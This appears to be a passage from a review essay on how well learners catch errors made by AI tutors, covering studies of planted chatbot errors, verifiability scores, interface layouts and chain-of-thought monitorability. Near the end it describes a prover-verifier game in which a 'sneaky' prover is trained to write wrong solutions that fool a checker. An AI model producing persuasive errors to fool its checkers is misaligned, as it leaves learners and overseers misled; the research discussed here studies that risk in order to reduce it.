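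Writers can therefore make derivations easier to check by stating more of their reasons. Inglis and Alcock warn against stating too many, because a reader who never has to work anything out may think less about the text. They also expect the right amount of detail to depend on the reader, as in the expertise reversal effect.

### Training people to explain each step

Another approach is to change how people read. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, argue that many students could judge proofs better than they do but don't read them thoroughly. They cite Weber (2009), in which students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument and some accepted one even after finding a logical flaw in it. Similarly, participants in Weber (2010) made mistakes because they checked whether each statement was correct but paid too little attention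 to the principle that was supposed to lead to it.

Hodds and colleagues tested self-explanation training. They told students to identify the main idea in each line, explain it using earlier lines or things they already knew, and consider whether they understood why the writer had used it. The students then saw an example and practised on a short proof without feedback.

In the first experiment, half of the 76 mathematics students, chosen at random, got the training, while the others read about the history of right-angled triangles. All then studied a proof about prime numbers, commented on it aloud line by line, and took a test with the proof still in front of them. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2. The effect size was d = 0.950, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained group.

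The trained students also gave about twice as many explanations of the steps, 11.5 compared with 5.8. The number of false explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

In the second experiment, Hodds and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Trained students looked at each spot for longer and moved between lines more often than untrained students, so in this respect they read more like the mathematicians in the earlier study. They also understood the proof better, scoring 7.6 out of 10 compared with 5.6.

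The third experiment tested a 15-minute training booklet in ordinary lectures with 107 first-year students, while a comparison group read a booklet on time management. The effect was smaller, with d = 0.410 immediately afterwards and d = 0.350 on a different proof 20 days later, possibly because the first experiment made everyone comment on each line and told the trained students to use what they had learned. In the lectures, students could read however they liked, which is closer to how people use a tutor's solution at home.

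All three experiments measured comprehension, with questions such as what a term meant or which justification best explained a line. Students did not have to decide whether a proof was valid, so the experiments did not measure error detection.

The training might still help people find errors. To explain why a step follows, a reader has to notice that it needs a reason and work out what the reason is. These are the first two tasks in checking the step. In the matrix argument above, a student who tried to explain the third step might realise that it relies on a rule about products, but would still need to know that the rule is false for matrices. Asking why a step follows could also lead people to assume that it does, and to invent a reason for a wrong step. The finding on false explanations is no evidence that the training reduces this risk.

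In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid. The readers' eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks. This evidence is indirect, but if people read in much the same way for both purposes, training that improves one kind of reading could well improve the other.

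The same result casts some doubt on the earlier prediction that people who study a derivation will catch fewer errors than people who set out to judge it. It does not refute the prediction, because people who look at the same lines for the same length of time may differ in whether they check that the lines are true. A direct test would give trained and untrained readers a mixture of correct and incorrect derivations, tell some to learn the method and others to find mistakes, and count the errors they catch and the correct steps they reject.

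## Do learners notice when an AI tutor is wrong?

Learners miss many of an AI tutor's errors while they are studying, but can do much better when asked to judge a solution. In one experiment, people learning statistics reported about 15% of a chatbot's errors. In another, engineering students who had to accept or reject short physics solutions rejected 92% of the wrong ones. The experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the instruction to judge.

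### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every answer let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

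*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), published by the institute where Li works, reports the main figures. On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also made participants less confident in their own ability.

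Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button. But if many had noticed errors and then looked up the right answers, their practice scores should have been closer to those of the other group. A report rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. A learner who pressed the button under every seventh answer, without reading any, would report about 14% of the errors.

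In interviews and surveys, one of the two main reasons for missed errors was that some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a poor strategy for a beginner, because a student who believes that (AB)² = A²B² sees no conflict when a tutor uses the rule. It also works badly for catching slips, even for people who know the topic. Readers don't know in advance what the last entry of row 3 should be, so they have no reason to notice a missing minus sign until they do the subtraction.

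Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li points out that chatbots seem competent because they sound eloquent and confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern among people using a chatbot to search for information. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to.

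Many students start with a high level of trust in AI. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed that language models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% thought the models could accurately check a student's own work for mistakes. This trust is mostly justified on routine problems, which makes it harder for students to doubt a particular line when they need to.

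People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who knew less statistics beforehand. The result on prior knowledge fits the prediction that learners who know less about a topic detect fewer errors, although it concerns practice scores and not the number of errors reported. Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics.

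### Errors that agree with the learner

Prior knowledge can also make an error harder to notice. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied an automatic grader in an introductory programming course. Students described in plain English what a piece of Python code did, and the grader marked the description right or wrong. It then showed model answers and a labelled diagram, regardless of the mark.

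The grader sometimes marked a wrong description as right, and many students then skimmed or skipped the model answers that could have shown them their mistake. Those who read the model answers seemed reluctant to conclude that they had been wrong. Stronger students detected fewer of the grader's errors than weaker ones, and their later results suffered more. The researchers suspect that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers.

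A student who asks an AI tutor to check a finished row reduction is in a similar position. If the tutor approves a derivation that contains an error, the student has little reason to look at it again.

The grader also marked some correct descriptions as wrong. This lowered later results among students surveyed online, but not among those the researchers interviewed. The interviewees had to explain their thinking after each piece of feedback, which may have protected them, though the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis. If so, the effect would resemble that of self-explanation training.

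### Wrong feedback that still helped

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) got a result that seems to contradict the statistics experiment. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half, or all of the cases. The learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

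Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always contained errors, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues report no such gain for the group with errors in half of the feedback. This does not show that feedback with some errors is worse than feedback with errors throughout, because one of two similar results can be statistically significant when the other narrowly is not.

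The researchers suggest that learners in the group with constant errors noticed them, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics. These learners took longer and felt more confused than learners without feedback, and learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. But the experiment did not vary how hard people thought, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

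Alternatively, much of the faulty feedback may still have been correct, so learners could learn the method without noticing the error, as they could from a solution with slip B.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared an accurate chatbot with one that made errors, whereas Steinbach and colleagues mainly compared faulty feedback with no feedback. A tutor that makes mistakes could be much worse than an accurate tutor and still be better than no tutor.

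Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate. This supports the prediction about knowledge more directly than the statistics experiment does. However, learners rated the feedback's overall accuracy, so the ratings don't show how many mistakes they noticed. A learner could give a low rating after spotting two or three obvious mistakes and missing the rest. Steinbach and colleagues also asked how useful the feedback seemed, but their summary gives opposite results in two places, so that measure is best left aside.

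### Asking for a verdict

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students whether each of four solutions by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was correct and how confident they were. Each solution consisted of an answer to a multiple-choice question about basic mechanics or electricity and magnetism, and a brief reason.

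| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

In total, the students rejected 70 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw (a detection rate of 92%) and 16 of the 76 correct ones (a false alarm rate of 21%). Deutsch and Oca write in one passage that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the counts show the opposite. They conclude that students do not reliably detect the model's errors, which seems harsh given that the students missed only 7.9% of them.

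Twelve of the 16 false alarms came from one correct solution, where the false alarm rate was 31.6%, compared with 10.5% on the other correct solution. There were only two correct and two wrong solutions, so different questions could have changed either rate considerably.

The survey also made detection easier than it would be at home. Before showing any solutions, it asked students how confident they were that they could detect AI hallucinations (false statements by a model), which gave them good reason to expect some. Students could also answer each multiple-choice question themselves and compare their choice with the model's, without following its reasoning.

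Students who used AI more often tended to give fewer correct verdicts, with a correlation of -0.36. Frequent use may make people less critical, or students who find physics hard may use AI more. In the statistics experiment, however, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Neither study assigned people to use AI more or less, so neither establishes whether experience helps.

Asking the model again would not have been a good check, because both wrong solutions in the survey came from questions on which GPT-5.1 had chosen the same wrong answer in most of its attempts. Deutsch and Oca had given it screenshots of 46 questions, 100 times each, and it answered correctly in 76% of its attempts at the mechanics questions and 57% of its attempts at the others.

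Finding the errors in a solution is harder than rejecting it. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students looked for three errors that OpenAI's o1 model had made in one problem. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. In total, they found 50 of a possible 90 errors, or 56%. One student solved the problem without looking at the model's output, got the same wrong answer and did not know how to continue. Solving a problem independently is a good check only if the solver does not make the same mistake as the model.

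### Trainee teachers and ChatGPT's linear systems

The experiment closest to linear algebra is a small one from Indonesia. In *Students' mathematical justification abilities in analyzing ChatGPT's answers*, Sutrisno AB, Pratama and colleagues (2025) asked 13 trainee mathematics teachers to give ChatGPT two problems on linear systems, decide whether its answers were correct and locate any errors. They collected the answers in April 2024. Five trainees misunderstood the instructions and did not analyse ChatGPT's work.

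Of the eight who did, five had received at least one wrong answer. One of the five accepted it as correct. The other four realised that something was wrong or that their own result differed, but none could show where ChatGPT had made its mistake, even though two had solved the problem correctly themselves.

The second problem asked for the smallest value of p² for which this system has a solution with x not equal to zero:

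(p² - 1)x + y = 0
-2x + (p² - 4)y = 0

Such a solution exists when the determinant of the coefficients is zero. This gives p⁴ - 5p² + 6 = 0, so p² is 2 or 3, and the answer is 2.

One trainee, whom the researchers call M4, got a different answer from ChatGPT:

1. The first equation gives y = (1 - p²)x.
2. Substituting this into the second gives -2x + (p² - 4)(1 - p²)x = 0.
3. The product of the two brackets is p² - 4 - p⁴ + 4p².
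4. The equation is therefore -2x + (p² - p⁴)x = 0.
5. Since x is not zero, p⁴ - p² + 2 = 0, which has no real solutions.

ChatGPT concluded that no value of p² works. Its first three steps are correct, but the fourth drops -4 and 4p² from the product. As with slip A in the running system, one wrong line made a solvable problem appear to have no solution.

M4 wrote that the answer was "wrong from the beginning". The answer was wrong, but the error was in the fourth step. If only the verdict had been scored, M4's response would have counted as a success. A tutor or overseer who wanted M4 to correct the derivation would have learned little from that response.

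A reader who suspects that p² = 2 can refute ChatGPT's conclusion without finding the error. When p² = 2, the two equations become x + y = 0 and -2x - 2y = 0, and (1, -1) solves both.

Another trainee, M5, asked ChatGPT the questions several times and kept the answers that were easiest to understand. Those answers happened to be correct, but this method would also favour a clear explanation of a false rule that the reader already believed.

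The study is too small to give a useful detection rate, and each trainee judged different output because ChatGPT's answers varied. But it does show that people who know how to solve a linear system may still be unable to find the wrong line in someone else's solution.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What people had to do | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Learn statistics and report any problems | Planted factual errors | About 15% reported |
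| *VArsity* | Find the errors in one solution | Three errors by o1 | 56% located |
| Deutsch and Oca | Accept or reject each solution | Two wrong solutions out of four | 92% rejected |

The percentages measure different things, and no experiment in the table changed one condition at a time. Four differences could help explain the gap.

One plausible but untested explanation for the difference is that only the engineering students were asked for a verdict. They had to decide whether each solution was right to finish the survey, while people in the statistics experiment were trying to solve practice problems and had to interrupt that work to report an error. This explanation agrees with the prediction that people who study a derivation catch fewer errors than people who judge it, but the eye-movement results of Panse and colleagues cast some doubt on it.

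**How common errors are.** Half of the solutions in the engineering survey were wrong, but AI tutors used in classrooms can be far more accurate. In a British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and found factual errors in only five. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues' *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people made diagrams with an AI system that failed 10, 30 or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors relied on it less. A learner whose tutor has been right for weeks may therefore stop checking, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this on learners.

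**Prior knowledge.** Every engineering student had taken, or was taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, while some participants in the statistics experiment were new to the topic. The ratings that Steinbach and colleagues collected support this explanation. The automatic grader is a partial exception, because the errors that its stronger students missed agreed with their own answers.

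How obvious an error is may affect whether learners notice it. Readers who have worked out the answer to a multiple-choice question can easily see that another choice is wrong, but they have nothing so definite to compare with a false statement in the middle of a fluent explanation. In linear algebra, substitution may easily expose a wrong triple, but not a false claim about why a method works. The researchers did not measure how obvious their errors were, so this explanation has the least evidence.

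Outside experiments, users are rarely asked to judge whether an AI's answer is correct. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In 78% of the cases where the AI failed, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left. Either way, a company that relies on complaints will not hear about most of its model's failures.

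### Warnings, hedging and shorter answers

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested such a notice on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. Some students, chosen at random within each class, read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully.

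Surprisingly, the warned students asked for more hints than the unwarned students, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Both groups made about as many mistakes of their own, and the warned students did not take significantly longer. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to clarify hints they doubted, and that others became less sure of themselves.

Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors, so the experiment could not measure whether learners notice mistakes. Cancelled classes also kept many students from taking the final test. The result therefore shows that a warning changes what learners do, but not that it makes them better at checking.

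Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to the chatbot's answers. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. Perhaps a gap between a reason and a conclusion is easier to see with less text around it. But shortening a row reduction by leaving out intermediate matrices could make slips harder to find.

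The other change made the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners then adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This is not surprising, because a doubt attached to every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can make people warier of everything, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Learners who stop using the chatbot also lose its correct explanations. To help learners tell right answers from wrong ones, the chatbot would have to express doubt more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Li and colleagues call for more credible signals.

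None of these experiments showed learners which particular step was suspicious. The prediction that novices benefit more from a mark next to the error than from a general warning is therefore still untested for AI tutors.

### Practising on a model's mistakes

A teacher can also turn a model's errors into class material. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a class of 28 fifth-graders in Taiwan in *Enhancing students' authentic mathematical problem-solving skills and confidence through error analysis*. The researchers chose word problems of which GPT-4 had solved only 40% in a trial run. The children asked GPT-4 for a solution, then ticked the correct steps, corrected the wrong ones and put a question mark next to anything they didn't understand. They explained their conclusions to a small group and then to the class. A second class of 31 solved the same problems with ordinary teaching.

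After ten weeks, the class that had analysed GPT-4's solutions scored 5.71 on a problem-solving test and the other class scored 4.58. This difference was not significant in the paper's results (p = 0.069), although it is described as significant in the abstract. Among lower-achieving children, the difference was significant (4.86 compared with 3.40). Each group was a single class, so other differences between the classes could explain the higher scores.

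The test measured how well the children solved problems, so it is unclear whether they became better at finding errors. In an interview, one child recalled noticing errors in GPT-4's solution only after a classmate pointed them out. Group discussion may therefore have helped children find some errors they would have missed alone.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people where a model tends to fail, so that they would know when not to rely on it. Twenty participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions on various subjects, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

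After the training, accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 31% in high-school statistics and from 50% to 8% in machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after online workers in a pilot gave unreliable answers.

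Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching. For a group of similar questions,

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers
error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

A warning about the group would address many of the model's errors if coverage is high, and would seldom lead people to reject a correct answer if the error ratio is high. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones.

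In the linear algebra benchmark LinAlg-Bench, models gave 662 wrong answers on five-by-five matrices. Of these, 296 were on eigenvalue problems, and the models got only four eigenvalue problems right. A warning about eigenvalue problems would have a coverage of 45% (the share of all wrong answers) and an error ratio of 74 (wrong answers per right answer), so it would clearly be worth teaching. On matrix rank, the models gave 35 wrong answers and 165 right ones. A warning about rank would have a coverage of 5% and an error ratio of 0.21, which is too low to justify teaching it.

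However, five of the ten models made 34 of the 35 rank errors. The error ratio for those five is 34/66, or 0.52, which is just high enough, while for the other five it is 1/99. A useful warning therefore has to name the model, and it goes out of date when a new version replaces that model. The participants in this experiment learned about GPT-3.5, whose weaknesses are of little use in predicting those of a tutor in late 2026.

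An earlier experiment, by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023, used similar training and found no improvement in how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this was the wrong measure, because someone can know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. A student who doubts a tutor's eigenvector can check it by multiplying it by the matrix, but checking an explanation of why a method works requires a textbook, a teacher or enough knowledge to judge the argument.

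## What can a reader learn from the steps a model shows?

Verifiability is how much a model's written steps help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the steps reflect how the model reached the answer. The evidence on both is fairly discouraging. In a small experiment, students judged a model's answers about as well without its steps as with them. Tests from late 2026 also show that a leading model can solve much harder problems without writing any steps than its predecessors could, so the steps it does write may have less to do with how it reached the answer.

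### A score for verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure verifiability. A rater, either a person or an AI model, sees a question and a model's answer and decides whether the answer is right. A rater then makes the same decision with access to the model's justification, meaning the steps or explanation the model shows its user.

The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the verdict based on the answer alone was correct. The balanced verifiability score, v<sub>bal</sub>, is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification, calculated for each group and then averaged across the four.

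Suppose a tutor solves 100 linear systems, 80 of them correctly, and a rater produces these results:

| Tutor's answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Answers | Judged correctly with the steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 63 | 0.90 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

The score is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.675. The rater judged 79 of the 100 answers correctly. Someone who accepted every answer unread would judge 80 correctly, but their four shares would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.5. A rater who ignored the steps and repeated the earlier verdicts would also score 0.5, as would someone tossing a coin, on average. The attentive rater scores higher than these three because the 20 wrong answers count as much as the 80 right ones.

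A high score still doesn't prove that the steps helped, because a rater who ignored them and solved every system from scratch would also correct many of the earlier verdicts. Comparing raters' accuracy with and without the steps is a more direct test.

### Nineteen students, with and without the steps

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers, half of them wrong, to school competition problems. The students had first passed a screening test in which they judged other model solutions. Each student then judged eight answers with the model's steps and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. They had about three minutes per problem, could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more for accuracy.

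The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With roughly 140 judgments in each condition, the gap is about four judgments, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steps do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped these readers. The paper reports only the students' overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the steps affected missed errors and false alarms differently.

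One likely reason is that the students could work out much of each problem themselves. Someone who can substitute (1, 2, -1) into the system in the running example does not need to see the elimination to accept the answer. Reading a solution also takes time that a student could spend solving the problem.

The steps did help raters who had not worked anything out. Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to give an immediate one-word verdict, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% of the time with the steps. When they could reason briefly first, they reached 85.0% from the answer alone, so brief reasoning helped them about as much as the model's steps did. The 55.0% somewhat exaggerates the raters' difficulty, because the researchers had picked the 40 answers so that an AI rater's quick verdicts would be right on exactly half of them.

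Novices who cannot solve a system might resemble the AI raters that answered immediately, and gain more from the steps than these students did. But the screening test excluded such novices from the experiment.

### More accurate models, harder errors

The rest of the paper's results come from AI raters, because collecting so many human judgments would have been impractical. On the 40 problems, agreement between AI raters and students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, although statisticians usually call it moderate.

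The researchers followed two small open models through their training. The table gives the results for one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Of the wrong answers the rater had accepted from the answer alone, the last column gives the share the rater caught after seeing the steps.

| Training stage | Answers right | v<sub>bal</sub> | Accepted errors caught with the steps |
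|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| After imitating example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write like the preferred one. After this training, the model got many more answers right, but the last column fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that the training makes all responses more fluent, including wrong ones, which removes cues that could have alerted a reader.

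This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Preference training roughly halved the number of wrong answers, and those that remained were probably on harder problems, where errors are harder for a rater to see regardless of how the model writes. The measurements also vary by more than the fall itself. For the same finished model and the same class of errors, the paper gives 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 in three comparisons. The second model, OLMo2-7B, showed a smaller fall on the word problems (from 0.612 to 0.574) and none on competition problems.

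In Zhu and colleagues' figures, v<sub>bal</sub> was between 0.05 and 0.13 higher in the final release than in the base model, for both models and on all four sets of questions. They nevertheless conclude that training of this kind leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. Tulu's gain on the word problems came entirely from right answers, which raters became better at recognising, while wrong answers became somewhat harder to catch.

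A larger problem is that the steps shown by stronger models may be less useful for finding errors. On the word problems, three small models scored between 0.760 and 0.804, while four that the paper calls frontier models scored between 0.569 and 0.653. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% of the answers right. When it was wrong and the rater had accepted its answer, the rater found the error from its steps only 7% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

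Llama 4 Maverick is an exception to the pattern, since it had the best score on competition problems despite answering 90.3% of them correctly. Very accurate models also leave few errors to measure. DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of those problems correctly, which leaves about three wrong answers for every 200 questions.

The raters were small models that gave a verdict without reasoning first, so part of the result may be due to the raters being weaker than the writer. Someone learning linear algebra from a leading AI tutor is in much the same position. The tutor will rarely be wrong, but its few mistakes may be on problems that the learner cannot solve either.

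### Rewriting the justification

If fluent writing hides errors, plainer writing might make them easier to see. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in three styles without changing the answer. One style used numbered steps, one was more formal, and one removed repetition. On the word problems, every style lowered v<sub>bal</sub> by 0.015 to 0.080 for all three models they tried. On competition problems, the changes were small and went in both directions.

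Numbering the steps was particularly harmful in justifications by Llama3.1-8B. Raters who had accepted a wrong word-problem answer when they saw only the answer caught the mistake 56% of the time after reading a justification without numbered steps, but 38% of the time when the steps were numbered. A neat list may make a wrong solution look more careful than it is.

The researchers then tried a method they call reflect-and-rephrase:

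1. The original model answers the same question several more times.
2. A second model compares the justification with these alternatives and notes where they disagree.
3. It rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps are visible, and keeps the final answer.

A derivation for the running system might lose a minus sign and end with (7, -2, 1). If most of the alternatives reach (1, 2, -1), the rewritten version might include a note that 11 - 12 appears to give -1, not 1, so the last entry of row 3 needs checking.

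This method raised v<sub>bal</sub> for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. Most of the improvement was on wrong answers. For Tulu's word problems, the share of accepted errors that raters caught went from 0.424 to 0.606. But raters became slightly worse at accepting right answers from Llama3.1-8B on competition problems.

Reflect-and-rephrase helps because it adds the information that other attempts reached different answers. A reader could get much of the same benefit by looking at those answers directly. The method also depends on the attempts making different mistakes. In the physics survey by Deutsch and Oca, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in most of its attempts, and comparing such attempts would tend to make the wrong answer look right.

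For factual questions, comparing attempts did not help consistently. Having a stronger model check each claim and insert a note beside the doubtful ones raised the score in every case tested, by 0.026 to 0.086. Worked-example research predicted that novices would need a mark like this next to the error, but the readers here were AI models.

Making the model sound less certain helped very little. The researchers ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to express doubt. If confidence had tracked correctness, rewriting only some of the responses would have worked best. Instead, rewriting all or none of them usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. This fits the mixed results of the statistics chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer.

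### The same steps in a different layout

People caught more errors when researchers changed how the steps appeared on screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American undergraduates to one of four formats and analysed the results of 125 of them. With no time limit, each student judged ten solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems and named the faulty step if a solution seemed wrong.

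One group read plain text. The other three used interactive pages that kept the problem beside the solution, listed the important quantities, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. The steps were short text passages, lines of simple code, or a graph whose arrows connected each result to the numbers used to calculate it. Students could step forwards and backwards with buttons.

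| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, and did not differ significantly from each other in how many solutions students judged correctly. None of the pairwise differences in time was significant. (The paper gives exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons are the ones to go by.)

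Nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The scores are therefore close to detection rates and measure almost nothing about false alarms. A layout that simply made people more suspicious would also have raised them. However, the graph raised accuracy in locating errors by 19 percentage points, more than it raised overall accuracy. This suggests that suspicion is not the whole explanation, because suspicion alone wouldn't help a reader find the wrong step.

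The students had all taken mathematics beyond high school, so they presumably knew the arithmetic. The plain-text group still misjudged about a quarter of the solutions, more likely because of inattention or the effort of keeping track of numbers than a lack of knowledge. The experiment is therefore more relevant to slips than to conceptual errors.

### Why layout helped when restyling did not

Zhou and colleagues found that presentation matters, while Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the presentation does not help. The findings differ partly because the teams changed different things. Zhu's team reworded justifications, and readers still had to find the relevant numbers themselves. Zhou's team kept the reasoning the same but used interactive pages that put each number next to its source, which makes a wrong or miscopied value easier to spot. The pages also summarized the problem,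 so readers had something to compare the steps with.

The readers differed too. A person has to remember several numbers while scrolling between the problem and the solution. Similarly, in worked-example research on geometry, students learned more when the explanation was inside the diagram than when it was beside it. An AI rater receives the whole text at once and may not benefit from colours or a better layout.

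In addition, Zhou and colleagues used planted errors, while the AI raters judged mistakes that models had made. A planted error often contradicts something else on the page, such as a quantity in the problem. A model's own mistake may be more consistent with the rest of the solution, and a second model that rewrites the text may remove the remaining signs of it. No experiment has given people and AI raters the same solutions in both kinds of format, so we cannot tell which difference matters most.

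For row reduction, the results suggest keeping the original system in view and highlighting the entries that go into each subtraction. In slip A, where the writer computes 4 - 2 as 3, a reader would then see the 4, the 2 and the 3 together. Highlighting would not help with (AB)² = A²B², where the error is in the rule and every symbol on the right also appears on the left. Experts may also find these aids distracting, given the expertise reversal effect.

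The solutions in this experiment had four to seven steps, while a full chain of thought can have more than a hundred, including false starts. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a faulty chain of thought and asked how they would diagnose it. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises, partly because the model kept revising earlier claims. Some checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew, so they too relied on information from outside the text.

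Many products avoid this problem by showing only a summary of the chain of thought, or a tidy solution that the model writes afterwards. A short solution is easier to check for validity, but the reader no longer sees the abandoned attempts or any doubts expressed along the way.

### Training models to be easier to check

Another approach is to train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game on grade-school problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The prover earned rewards for solutions that really were correct in its "helpful" role, and for wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions, which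 made it less likely to accept wrong ones.

Although the verifier was a model, people under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Writing that persuades a checker is therefore useful only if the training also penalises persuasive errors.

The helpful prover trained with this method solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get answers right, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. A 2026 follow-up by Kim and Lee aims to reduce this loss. Zhu and colleagues also see training for verifiability as the next step, since their own methods only rewrite text that a finished model has produced.

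More recent work trains for a different quality. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a chain of thought C and an output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before reading the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. The reward is high if reading the chain of thought makes the output much easier to predict. Computing the reward requires neither correct answers nor a separate checker that the model could learn to fool.

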